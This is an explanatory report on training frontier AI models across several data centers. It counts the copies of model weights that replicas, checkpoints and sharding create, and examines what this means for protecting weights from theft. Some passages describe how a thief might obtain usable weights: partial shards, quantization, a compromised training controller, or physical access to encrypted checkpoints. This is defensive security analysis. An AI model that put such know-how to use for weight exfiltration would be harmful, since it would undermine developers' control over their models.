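# Training frontier AI models across several data centers: how many copies of the weights it creates, and what that means for security

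## What counts as a copy of a model's weights?

A large AI model is, in practice, a long list of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them. During training, thousands of specialized chips process an enormous body of text for weeks or months, repeatedly changing every weight slightly so that the model predicts the text better. Most training runs take place inside one data center, a facility that houses these chips with the power and cooling they need. Some of the largest runs now span several data centers that work on the same model at once. Google reported training its Gemini Ultra model this way, and Microsoft built its Fairwater sites for this purpose.

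The plans security specialists have drawn up to protect the weights of the most capable models rely on keeping those weights in a few heavily guarded places. Whether the plans can work when training spans several data centers depends on how many copies of the weights such training creates and where those copies are. People use the word "copy" for several different things, so its meaning needs to be clarified first.

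### Why a thief wants the weights

RAND (2024), an American research organization that studied how to secure model weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Anyone rebuilding those models would also need the training data and the developers' own improvements to the training method. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained model without paying to train it.

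To run the stolen model, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it notes that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The stolen copy runs without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer puts around its own service, and the developer cannot take it back. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

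### What the chips hold during training

Weights are only a small part of what the chips hold in memory during training. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, and calculate which way and how strongly to change each weight. These corrections are called gradients. Software called the optimizer then turns the gradients into actual changes to the weights. Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, keeps two running values for each weight: an average of its recent gradients and a measure of how much they vary. Developers need these extra values, called the optimizer state, to continue training smoothly, but not to run the model.

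Training software also keeps two versions of the weights because of rounding. Chips calculate faster with 2-byte numbers than with longer ones, but a single step often changes a weight by too little to show up in a 2-byte number. The software therefore calculates with a 2-byte working copy and applies the changes to a more precise 4-byte master copy, from which it makes a new working copy for the next step.

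The running example is a model with one trillion weights, also called parameters. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, so each byte used to store a weight adds 1 TB to the size of a copy.

| What the chips hold | Bytes per weight | Example model | Enough to run the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 2 TB | Yes |
| Master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB | Yes |
| Optimizer state (two values) | 8 | 8 TB | No |
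| Gradients | 2 | 2 TB | No |

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on training large models with less memory, gives this count, which comes to about 16 TB for a trillion parameters. The same figures appear in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026). The gradients last for only one step. To resume training, a developer must keep the master copy and the optimizer state, which total 12 TB and can reasonably be called the "training state".

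Engineers often count the master copy as part of the optimizer state, as Rajbhandari and colleagues do. For security it belongs with the weights, because anyone who obtains the 12 TB of optimizer state can discard two thirds of it and round the rest to get the model.

The 12 TB is a conventional figure, and a developer trying to save space could use much less. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduced the 16 bytes per parameter to 7 and cut the size of saved snapshots by more than half. Storing Adam's values in 2 bytes instead of 4 reduces the training state from 12 bytes per parameter to 8, according to the accounting in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

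No single chip can hold 2 TB, let alone 16 TB. Rajbhandari and colleagues considered spreading their trillion-parameter model over 1,024 chips with 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory each. A replica is a group of chips that together hold one complete copy of the weights and process their own share of the training data. Large runs use many replicas in parallel and combine their updates, a method called data parallelism.

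Chip memory also loses its contents when the power fails, and in a cluster of thousands of machines something often breaks. The training software therefore saves a snapshot of the model, called a checkpoint, to disk at regular intervals. For the example model, a checkpoint that allows training to resume takes about 12 TB. One that holds only the 2-byte weights, for running the model, takes 2 TB.

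### Four ways to count

A complete copy is a full set of weights that someone could use to run the model, whether it sits on one machine or is spread across many machines in one place. Even with this definition, "the number of copies" can mean four different numbers.

An engineer might count the complete copies in chip memory, which equals the number of replicas (the working copy and the master copy share the same chips, so they count as one). A storage administrator would count saved checkpoints. Someone paying for physical security would count the sites, meaning facilities with their own perimeter and staff, that hold at least one complete copy. An investigator after a leak would count the groups of people or systems that had access.

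These numbers can change independently. The table below starts with one replica and one checkpoint in one building, where two groups can reach the weights: the training team and the building's staff, who have physical access to the machines. Each later row changes one thing from that starting point.

| Change | Complete copies in chip memory | Saved checkpoints | Sites with a complete copy | Groups with access |
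|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Run ten replicas in the same building | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep thirty checkpoints on the same disks | 1 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Let a research team work with the weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Run another replica in a second building | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ten replicas in one building generally don't create ten times the exposure of one, because the same fence, staff and network surround them all and a thief needs only one. A second building adds a single copy to chip memory, but it also adds a perimeter, guards, maintenance crews and a link between the buildings that somebody could tap. The research team adds no copies or locations, yet it may be the most likely source of a leak.

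Untracked copies are a greater security risk than any row in the table. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among its 38 ways of stealing weights, and notes that such a copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. A researcher can create one in an afternoon by putting the weights on a separate server for an experiment. Regulators have started to ask for a count. The European Union's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI calls for a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Such a registry would give the number of sites directly, but less information about who can access the weights at each one.

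### Hard cases

If the example model is spread over a thousand chips in one building, each chip holds about 2 GB of weights, which is useless by itself, but the building holds one complete copy. Training software constantly reassembles the pieces. One standard operation, the all-gather, collects the slices of a block of numbers from all the chips and gives every chip the whole block. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* includes it among the basic steps of distributed training. Whoever controls that software can get the full set of weights.

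If half of those chips, with half of the weights, move to a second building, neither building holds a complete copy, but each still holds 1 TB, which may be enough for a thief. RAND notes that models perform decently when each weight is reduced to 4 bits, or half a byte, which would shrink the example model to 0.5 TB. It adds that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts, a common design that consists of many partly separate sub-networks. RAND advises assuming that the size that matters is at most a tenth of the stored size, or 200 GB for the example model. It gave this advice for setting limits on outgoing data, but the same reasoning applies to buildings, and each of the two here holds five times that size.

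The thief could also take one half this month and the other half next month. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) addresses this threat for models that strangers train and serve on pooled computers, where no participant should be able to take the whole model. Each participant holds only part of the weights, and the method keeps changing them so that parts taken at different times do not fit together, while the model works exactly as before. An ordinary training run has no such defense. Its weights change at every step, but so slightly that halves from nearby steps would probably still make a working model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) counts a model as unextractable only if getting a usable version out would take more computing power than training from scratch. Two buildings that belong to one company and share administrators and a network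 fall far short of that standard. Once the software writes a full checkpoint to disks in either building, that building holds a complete copy.

An encrypted checkpoint is unreadable without its key, so it counts as a saved checkpoint but not as a complete copy of the weights. A warehouse that stores only such files does not hold a complete copy, but it would if the key were on a server in the same building. RAND warns that encryption alone does not stop an attacker with physical access, who can plant a device or a program and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. A thief can also keep the encrypted file for years in the hope of getting the key later.

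A chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for the highest of RAND's five levels of weight protection, calls for decryption only inside the chip and for large transfers of protected weights to travel on encrypted physical media. Under such rules, a drive in transit holds only an encrypted checkpoint, while the chips at either end hold complete copies.

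An early checkpoint of a model still in training is also a complete copy, because it runs, but it is a copy of a weaker model. Its value to a thief depends on when the developer saved it. If costs accrue evenly, a checkpoint from the midpoint of a $78 million run represents about $39 million of training. With the full 12 TB checkpoint and suitable data, code and chips, the thief could continue the training. With only the 2 TB of weights, the thief can use the model as it is or resume training less smoothly. Thiergart and colleagues reserve the strictest protection for models that pass capability thresholds, which each organization sets for itself. An early checkpoint may fall below those thresholds. But the developer learns that a model has passed one only by testing it, and by then the training software may have saved many checkpoints under looser rules.

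Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across distant facilities may be infeasible under their draft, or may need a very different approach from current practice. How serious that conflict is depends on whether training across several sites increases the number of places that hold a complete copy of the weights and, if so, whether that weakens protection at a few heavily secured sites.

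## Which frontier models have been trained across several data centers, and why?

Google has stated in its technical reports that it trained Gemini models in more than one data center. Microsoft has built two sites about 700 miles apart and linked them so that they can train one model together, but in its announcements of the sites it did not name any model trained across both. For the other large developers, the public record consists mostly of chip counts, construction plans and outsiders' guesses.

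A company can build a link between two sites without ever training a model over it. A run described as using "multiple data centers" may also have stayed at one site, because companies often put several data center buildings on one campus.

### Google's Gemini models

Google's Gemini team described its first such run in *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models. The team trained the largest one, Gemini Ultra, on TPUv4 chips "across multiple datacenters". Google designs these AI chips and groups them into units of 4,096 called SuperPods. The run combined SuperPods in different data centers. Google split the model across the chips inside each SuperPod, gave each SuperPod different training data, and synchronized their updates to the model. According to the trade publication DCD, Google had trained its previous flagship, PaLM 2, in a single facility.

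Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD that the Gemini Ultra run used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", and that Google does not disclose how many. Google gave no distances either. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, mapped a plausible group of Google campuses: three sites about 15 miles from each other around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. The map is an analyst's estimate of Google's capacity in the region and doesn't establish where Gemini Ultra trained.

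Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer* that he thought Google had trained Gemini 1.5 in multiple metro areas, with some of the computing in each. He said without hedging that Google's largest runs use many groups of chips in several metro areas, all working synchronously, combining their updates at every step.

Dean also explained why the distance between data centers has little effect on training speed. A training step for a large model usually takes at least a few seconds, so a 50-millisecond delay between sites barely slows it, as long as the link can carry all the updates within the time of one step. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a signal can cross the continental United States and return in 50 milliseconds. Dean seems to have meant the 50-millisecond figure as an illustration, so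 it is weak evidence of how far apart Google's sites are.

Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that it had trained the next generation on multiple pods of 8,960 newer TPUv5p chips, again in several data centers. The report doesn't specify whether the data centers were at separate sites, but Dean's remark about Google's largest runs makes that likely. Google repeated the claim a year later in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) and added that the run had reached a goodput of 93%, meaning that the system spent 93% of its time making useful progress rather than recovering from failures. The first Gemini generation had reached 97% at a smaller scale.

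The fall in goodput from 97% to 93% shouldn't be attributed to the distance between sites, because a larger run has more parts that can fail, wherever they are, and hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. Goodput also leaves out any slowdown in the training steps themselves, which is the effect a slow link between sites would have.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

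In September 2025, Microsoft presented its first Fairwater site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*. The site's three buildings, on 315 acres, hold a single cluster of NVIDIA GPUs, the type of chip most companies use for AI. Microsoft said it was building identical sites elsewhere in the United States, and that its "AI WAN", a wide area network between data centers, would allow training across distant regions.

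The second site, in Atlanta, began operating in October 2025. Microsoft announced it the following month in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* and described the two sites as the start of an "AI superfactory". They are roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft listed OpenAI, its own AI Superintelligence Team and its Copilot products among the users.

The company also said that it had laid out 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network, but its two announcements differ on how much of this was new. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that Microsoft built some of the cables and repurposed others that it had acquired years earlier. In *Infinite scale*, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, wrote that it had delivered over 120,000 *new* fiber miles in a year. If Microsoft counted every strand of glass separately, as network operators usually do, a single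 cable with about 170 strands between Wisconsin and Atlanta would account for the whole 120,000 miles.

In November 2025, Microsoft described the linked sites as already in operation. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, said that the superfactory was running "one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware". But the Wisconsin site was still unfinished. ServerNews reported in *Microsoft Launched Its Most Powerful AI Data Center, Fairwater, in Wisconsin* (2026, in Russian) that the Wisconsin site was completed and officially started in June 2026, and that it has a working connection to the Georgia site. Part of the Wisconsin site may have run earlier, but the two sites could not have trained a model together at full size before the middle of 2026.

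Speirs did not say which job he meant, and neither Guthrie nor any other Microsoft executive named a model in these announcements. Both sites now operate, and Microsoft has built a link between them for joint training, but no public statement confirms that a particular model trained across both. The trade publication Data Center Frontier, in *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, called the pair an architectural experiment, which fairly describes what Microsoft has shown so far.

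In Microsoft's announcement, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said that developers need to train across multiple regions and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet because they haven't gotten to the scale". This is hard to reconcile with Google's record. Google had trained Gemini Ultra at several sites two years earlier, and four months before the announcement it had reported that the Gemini 2.5 run spanned multiple data centers.

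Russinovich may have meant that no developer had yet built a cluster too large for any single region. That narrower claim could be true, because Google has not published the size of its runs or the distance between its sites, and the 700 miles between Microsoft's sites may well be a greater distance. But Kurian had already given space and power as reasons for splitting Gemini Ultra's training in 2023, so Google had faced at least a smaller version of the problem.

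Microsoft's own models have not needed two sites. In *MAI-1*, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calculated from Microsoft's figures that the company pre-trained its in-house model on 8,192 GPUs in 459 hours of computing. Those GPUs are a few percent of the "hundreds of thousands" that Microsoft attributes to one Fairwater site. If a model has been trained across both sites, it is more likely to be one of OpenAI's.

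### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI has said little about where it trains its models. *Introducing GPT-4.5* says the model was trained on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", and the plural suggests more than one machine. ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*, a summary of a talk by OpenAI's engineers, lists new ways of training across multiple clusters among the project's achievements. But clusters can be next to each other, as in Kurian's description of several clusters within each site, so neither source shows that GPT-4.5 was trained on more than one campus.

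The best recent evidence comes from the networks inside OpenAI's data centers. OpenAI and several chip companies developed MRC, a protocol that spreads each transfer between chips over hundreds of network paths so that a broken cable does not stall the training run. In *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), OpenAI wrote that MRC runs at its site in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, and has helped to train multiple OpenAI models. This places OpenAI's training work at more than one site, but it doesn't show that any single run used two of them.

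If anything, OpenAI's anecdotes suggest that it trained a recent model for ChatGPT and Codex inside one cluster. During the training, its engineers rebooted four large network switches without first coordinating with the teams running jobs "in the cluster", though a single word is weak evidence. A technical paper on the protocol, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, also concentrates on making individual clusters larger, to well over 100,000 GPUs.

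There is no known first-hand confirmation that Anthropic, Meta or xAI has trained a model across several sites. DCD reported that Anthropic uses chips from both Google and Amazon, so it works in data centers belonging to at least two companies. But a developer can train a separate model with each supplier without connecting their data centers. Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, which GeekWire compared with Microsoft's superfactory, has seven buildings on more than 1,200 acres but counts as a single site by the definition used here.

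Elon Musk of xAI took the opposite approach to Microsoft's and advertised how many chips he had in one place. Mint's *Training AI models might not need enormous data centres* quoted his claim of 100,000 GPUs in one data center and his plan to buy 200,000, along with Mark Zuckerberg's promise that Meta would have 350,000. Zuckerberg's figure covers a whole fleet, so it doesn't show how Meta distributes its training across data centers.

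*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported hints that AI companies train across data centers more often than they announce. That may be right, since companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about their infrastructure, and Google disclosed doing so in only a sentence or two per report.

The clearest measurement comes from an NVIDIA demonstration with 3,072 GPUs. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model first in one data center, then in two about 1,000 kilometers apart, with roughly half of the GPUs in each. The divided setup reached over 96% of the single-site speed. A frontier run, however, has to pass far more data between its sites in the same time than this test did.

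| Model or site | Distance between sites | What is public | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Unknown | A training run at several sites | Google's *Gemini* report; Kurian, to DCD |
| Gemini 1.5 | Unknown, but in several metro areas | A training run with some computing in each area | Dean, to Patel |
| Gemini 2.5 | Unknown | A training run in several data centers | Google, in *Gemini 2.5* |
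| Nemotron-4 340B | About 1,000 km | A demonstration on about 3,000 GPUs | NVIDIA |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin and Atlanta | About 700 miles (1,100 km) | Two working sites with a link for joint training; no named model | Microsoft; ServerNews |
| GPT-4.5 | Unknown | Training on several "supercomputers", possibly at one site | OpenAI |
| Later OpenAI models | Unknown | Training hardware in Abilene and at Fairwater; no confirmed run across both | OpenAI |
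| Models from Anthropic, Meta and xAI | Unknown | No confirmed run across sites | None |

### Why developers spread a run over several sites

Electricity is the most commonly cited reason. Transformer cited expert predictions that by 2030 a frontier training run will need five gigawatts of power, about as much as New York City uses. Utilities struggle to deliver that much power to one place but can more easily supply several smaller sites in different counties or states.

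Microsoft gives the same explanation for its own network, saying that the availability of land and power made it attractive, and by now necessary, to spread the work over different locations. Guthrie wrote that the largest training jobs are quickly outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. GeekWire added that linked sites let the company draw on the grid in several regions instead of depending on the energy available in one. Microsoft was promoting its network, but Google made a similar point in 2023, when Kurian said that distribution allows a larger cluster "because of space and power considerations".

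Kurian mentioned resilience before size, saying that if one site has power issues, the other can keep the work going. But in synchronous training every chip waits for the slowest one, and Russinovich warned that one slow part leaves the rest of the GPUs idle. A second site therefore adds another place where something can go wrong, unless the software can drop the failed part and continue with the remaining chips. Google's software could do this within tens of seconds when a local group of chips failed in the Gemini 2.5 run.

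In Atlanta, Microsoft picked a location with a very reliable power grid and left out the usual backup for its GPUs, such as on-site generators and battery systems. It aims for power 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes without power in a year. A developer that accepts such outages saves money on each site, but it needs software that can either keep running when a whole site goes down or restart quickly.

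Linked sites also make it easier to keep expensive chips busy. Besides large training runs, a developer adjusts trained models, generates artificial training data and answers customers' requests. Guthrie wrote that the network lets Microsoft move such jobs between sites and connect older supercomputers with newer ones. This is a good reason to build the link even if no single model ever trains over it, so the link is weak evidence that a model was trained across sites.

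The case against spreading a run is that it slows training. Transformer quoted Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as explaining that every extra connection between chips adds a delay and that long cables have limited capacity. The article took the fact that companies still want giant data centers as a sign that the lost efficiency is substantial. That inference is plausible, but judging by NVIDIA's 96% figure, the loss can be small when the link is fast enough for the model. Giant data centers also have other advantages, since a company can supervise construction in one place and reuse the same staff and cooling systems.

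Microsoft put its racks on two floors to shorten the cables between them, then placed the next building 700 miles away. Both decisions make sense if the chips that exchange data most often stay in one building and only the less frequent exchanges cross the long link.

### Could one campus be enough?

Whether a developer needs several sites depends on the size of the run and how long the developer is willing to wait. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculated that a ten-gigawatt cluster with about 3.7 million NVIDIA GB200 chips could finish a run 100 times larger than the one for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known at the time, in about 100 days.

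These numbers imply about 2.7 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's assumption is reasonable, since Microsoft gives about 140 kilowatts for a 72-chip rack at Fairwater, or just under 2 kilowatts per chip for the rack alone. The following table scales Epoch AI's example down in proportion.

| Power | GB200 chips | Size of a 100-day run, compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
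| 0.1 GW | 37,000 | The same |
| 0.5 GW | 185,000 | 5 times |
| 1 GW | 370,000 | 10 times |
| 5 GW | 1.8 million | 50 times |
| 10 GW | 3.7 million | 100 times |

Microsoft says its Wisconsin site has hundreds of thousands of these chips. If that means between 200,000 and 400,000, the site uses roughly 0.5 to 1.1 gigawatts. On Epoch AI's assumptions, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's by itself in less than three weeks. The network OpenAI designed for its supercomputers connects about 131,000 GPUs in one cluster, which could do the same in about a month.

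So a single large campus is enough for a run several times larger than Grok 4's, but not for the five-gigawatt runs that forecasters expect by 2030. Those would need at least four or five times the Wisconsin site's current power. Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt example would need about ten such sites or more.

Campuses are also growing. ServerNews reported that Microsoft received permission in January 2026 to add 15 data center buildings to the existing three in Wisconsin. If each new building used as much power as each existing one, the campus would reach about 3 to 6.5 gigawatts, a range that includes the forecast for 2030. The permission doesn't guarantee enough electricity, though, and Microsoft may use the new buildings for other work.

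Google is working on a version of this alternative. In 2026 it introduced Virgo, a network that treats a whole campus as one system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Google designed it for work that has outgrown the space and power of a single building. Unlike linking Wisconsin to Atlanta, expanding a campus can keep the weights behind one security perimeter.

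A very large campus also creates a problem for the electricity grid, because the power use of all the chips in a large training job rises and falls together. Microsoft already compensates by running extra computing work during quiet moments, limiting the chips' power use and storing energy on site. The swings would probably grow with the size of the job, and on a single campus one part of the grid would have to absorb them all.

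A developer can also choose to train more slowly. A run 50 times the size of Grok 4's would take about 500 days on a one-gigawatt campus, or 100 days on five such campuses. Few developers would accept that delay while their competitors release new models several times a year. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take only 100 days on the one-gigawatt campus, so a developer could keep the weights at one site during training if it moved its other work elsewhere.

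## Does each site hold the whole model when sites train in lockstep?

Each site holds a complete copy of the weights if the sites divide the training data between them, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. This is because each site runs the entire model on its own share of the data. A developer can avoid this by dividing the model instead, with the early layers at one site and the later layers at another. Researchers have tested that on small clusters, but no developer is known to have trained a frontier model that way across distant sites.

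### One training step

In synchronous training, all replicas combine their updates at every step. Suppose two sites hold one replica each, and a particular weight is 0.500 at both.

1. Each replica runs its own batch of text through the model and calculates a gradient for the weight. The text differs, so site A gets 0.2 and site B gets 0.4.
2. The sites exchange their gradients and average them, which gives 0.3.
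3. Each site applies the average to its own copy. With a learning rate (the factor that scales every change) of 0.01, both copies go from 0.500 to 0.497.

With R replicas, the simplest update rule is new weight = old weight − learning rate × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R, where each g is one replica's gradient. Adam's running values are also the same on every replica, because each replica calculates them from the same average.

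The two copies start out identical and receive the same update at every step, so they stay identical throughout training. Neither is the original, and a thief would get the same model from either site. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), a report from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, describes this setup as the basic form of data parallelism, in which every participant holds the complete model and applies the same update.

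Each replica needs the whole model. To find out how a weight in the first layer affected the prediction, the chips have to run the text through every layer and then trace the error back. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, but different tokens use different ones, and Tao and colleagues point out that a batch as a whole can use all of them.

### The copies in Google's runs

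Google trained Gemini Ultra with data parallelism between SuperPods and split the model only among the chips within each SuperPod (model parallelism). Each SuperPod therefore held at least one complete copy of the model, as did every data center that housed one of these SuperPods.

A pod can also hold several copies of the model. Google trained the 7-billion-parameter version of its open model *Gemma* (2024) on 16 pods of 256 chips. Each pod was divided into 16 groups of 16 chips, and each group shared one copy, so the whole run had 256 copies.

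For Gemini Ultra, Google also used the copies to recover from machine failures. The software restored the lost part from an intact replica in another group of chips instead of reading a checkpoint from disk. According to *Gemini*, this made recovery much faster, and goodput on Google's largest job rose from 85% to 97%. If the intact replica was in another data center, the recovery sent the weights themselves over the link between the two sites. Google hasn't disclosed whether that happened.

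A single program directed the entire run, and the same was true of the next generations. According to *Gemini 2.5*, this controller has a global view of the system and can run code on the machines that host the chips. Someone who took over the controller could therefore probably reach the copies of the weights at every site without entering any of the sites.

Epoch AI estimated that the Gemini 2.5 run used between 2 and 20 pods, which implies at least one copy of the weights per pod. It also suspected that the pods were in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. If so, all the copies were at one site, although the buildings count as several data centers.

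### Working out the count

Assume a run on 100,000 chips in which 1,000 chips form one replica. The run has 100 replicas, wherever the chips are.

| Arrangement | Copies at each site | Complete copies in chip memory | Sites with a complete copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site with 100,000 chips | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Two sites with 50,000 chips each | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Four sites with 25,000 chips each | 25 | 100 | 4 |
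| Sites with 90,000 and 10,000 chips | 90 and 10 | 100 | 2 |
| Two sites with 100,000 chips each | 100 | 200 | 2 |

Dividing a fixed number of chips between two sites moves half of the copies to the second site without creating more, but it doubles the number of places a thief could target. The small site in the fourth row needs as much protection as the large one, because it holds ten copies of the same model and a thief needs only one. In the last row, the developer adds a second site to get more computing power, so the number of copies and the number of sites both double.

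Epoch AI's design for a ten-gigawatt training run uses data parallelism across 23 sites, linked in a ring by 4,800 km of fiber. Every site, including the smallest at about 300 megawatts, would hold a complete copy of a hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model. At 2 bytes per weight, each copy would take up 144 TB.

The assumption of 1,000 chips per replica is on the high side for publicly documented runs. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training models over the internet. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek et al., 2025), an ETH Zurich study of training across data centers, reports that the run had 128 replicas, so each used 128 GPUs. Google demonstrated an even larger job in 2023 that ran on 199 pods, each storing its own replica, according to *Google Cloud demonstrates the world’s largest distributed training job* (Anantharaman, 2023).

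| Model | Chips | Chips per replica | Complete copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 4,096 | 16 | 256 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 16,384 | 128 | 128 |
| Google's 2023 demonstration, up to 128 billion parameters | 50,944 | 256 | 199 |

If 100,000 chips worked in replicas of 128, there would be about 780 copies instead of 100, but still two sites. The number of copies depends mostly on how engineers fit the model into the chips' memory, while the number of sites depends on where the developer built its data centers.

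### How sharding changes the count

Much of the software engineers use for training is designed to avoid storing the same numbers a hundred times. Sharding does this by dividing data among chips so that each stores only a slice. The ZeRO method, from the Microsoft paper that supplied the memory figures for the example model, shards in stages. The first stage divides the optimizer state among the replicas, and later stages also divide the gradients and finally the weights.

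Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) applies the same idea to everything. *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) describes how the software splits each layer equally over a group of chips. Before a chip can calculate with a layer, it collects the missing slices from the others, and it discards them afterward.

If all 100,000 chips formed one such group, the cluster would store one copy of the weights instead of 100. With half of the chips at each of two sites, each site would store only half of the model. But every chip rebuilds every layer in turn, so the whole model would still pass through both sites during each step. Anyone who could record one chip's memory throughout a single pass would have all the weights. The link between the sites would also have to carry the weights themselves at every step.

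Developers have a practical reason to avoid this arrangement anyway. Collecting the slices takes longer as the number of chips grows, and *TorchTitan* (2024), which documents a PyTorch training package, warns that at some point adding more GPUs becomes worthless. The usual remedy is a hybrid in which chips shard the model within small groups, and each group holds a complete replica that it keeps in step with the others.

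Placing each group inside one site keeps most of the traffic local. NVIDIA did this in a test with two data centers 1,000 km apart, sharding the optimizer state within each data center and keeping a full set of shards at both. A thief at either site could therefore have taken the entire training state.

The following table applies these options to the example run at two equal sites.

| What the software shards | Stored copies of the weights | Stored copies of the optimizer state | Sites with a complete copy |
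|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Optimizer state, within each site | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Weights and optimizer state, within each site | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weights and optimizer state, across both sites | 1 | 1 | None in storage, but both during every step |

Sharding can cut the number of stored copies from 100 to 2, or even to 1, but a thief can still get the whole model at either site.

The trend may even be toward more stored copies. Tao and colleagues used FSDP for their earlier models but abandoned it for mixture-of-experts models. FSDP repeatedly collected and discarded all the weights, although each token used only a few of them, and training slowed as the model gained experts. Their new system keeps the weights in place and shards only the master copy and the optimizer state. Gemini 2.5 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so other large developers probably face the same trade-off.

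### What the link between sites has to carry

At 200 km per millisecond, a signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel the 700 miles (about 1,130 km) between Microsoft's Fairwater sites and at least 11.3 milliseconds to make a round trip.

Cables don't run in straight lines, and equipment along the way adds delay. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, roughly twice the minimum for that distance. At the same ratio, a round trip between the Fairwater sites would take about 24 milliseconds, or 0.24% of a ten-second training step.

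As Dean explained, a delay this short hardly matters when the sites exchange data once per step, but it rules out methods that exchange data much more often. Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside each layer over several chips, which must combine their results after every layer. A model with 100 layers would need 200 exchanges, one per layer going forward and one per layer going back. At 5.6 milliseconds each, the chips would wait 1.1 seconds for every small batch. If a step had 16 small batches run one after another, they would wait about 18 seconds in a step that should take ten seconds.

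Chen and colleagues also exclude expert parallelism, which spreads the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model across chips, because it requires heavy traffic in every layer. That leaves data parallelism and pipeline parallelism as the candidates for the link between sites, and NVIDIA reached the same conclusion.

Bandwidth is the bigger constraint for data parallelism. The example model's gradients take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Exchanging them within a ten-second step requires 1.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s) in each direction.

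This figure assumes that each site combines its own gradients before it sends anything. Otherwise, 50 replicas at one site would send 50 sets of gradients, or 100 TB. NVIDIA's software avoids this in three steps:

1. The chips inside each data center add up their gradients, so that each chip ends up with the local total for one slice of the model.
2. Each chip exchanges its slice with the other data center, and the two totals become one.
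3. The chips inside each data center share the finished slices, so that every replica has the complete result.

The traffic on the long link then depends on the size of the model, not the number of chips. NVIDIA also splits the exchange into chunks and sends them while the chips are still calculating, which removes most of the remaining waiting time.

The bandwidth a developer needs depends on how much of each step the exchange can take up. Epoch AI assumed the worst case, in which the chips sit idle during the exchange, and limited the exchange to 5% of the calculation time.

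| Step time | Time for the exchange | Bandwidth needed each way for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The whole step | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| 5 seconds | The whole step | 3.2 Tbit/s |
| 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 32 Tbit/s |
| 5 seconds | 0.25 seconds | 64 Tbit/s |

A company that owns its cables could provide any of these bandwidths. Epoch AI assumes that one pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or about 51 Tbit/s. The bandwidth in the first row requires only two of these channels, and the bandwidth in the last row requires two pairs of fibers.

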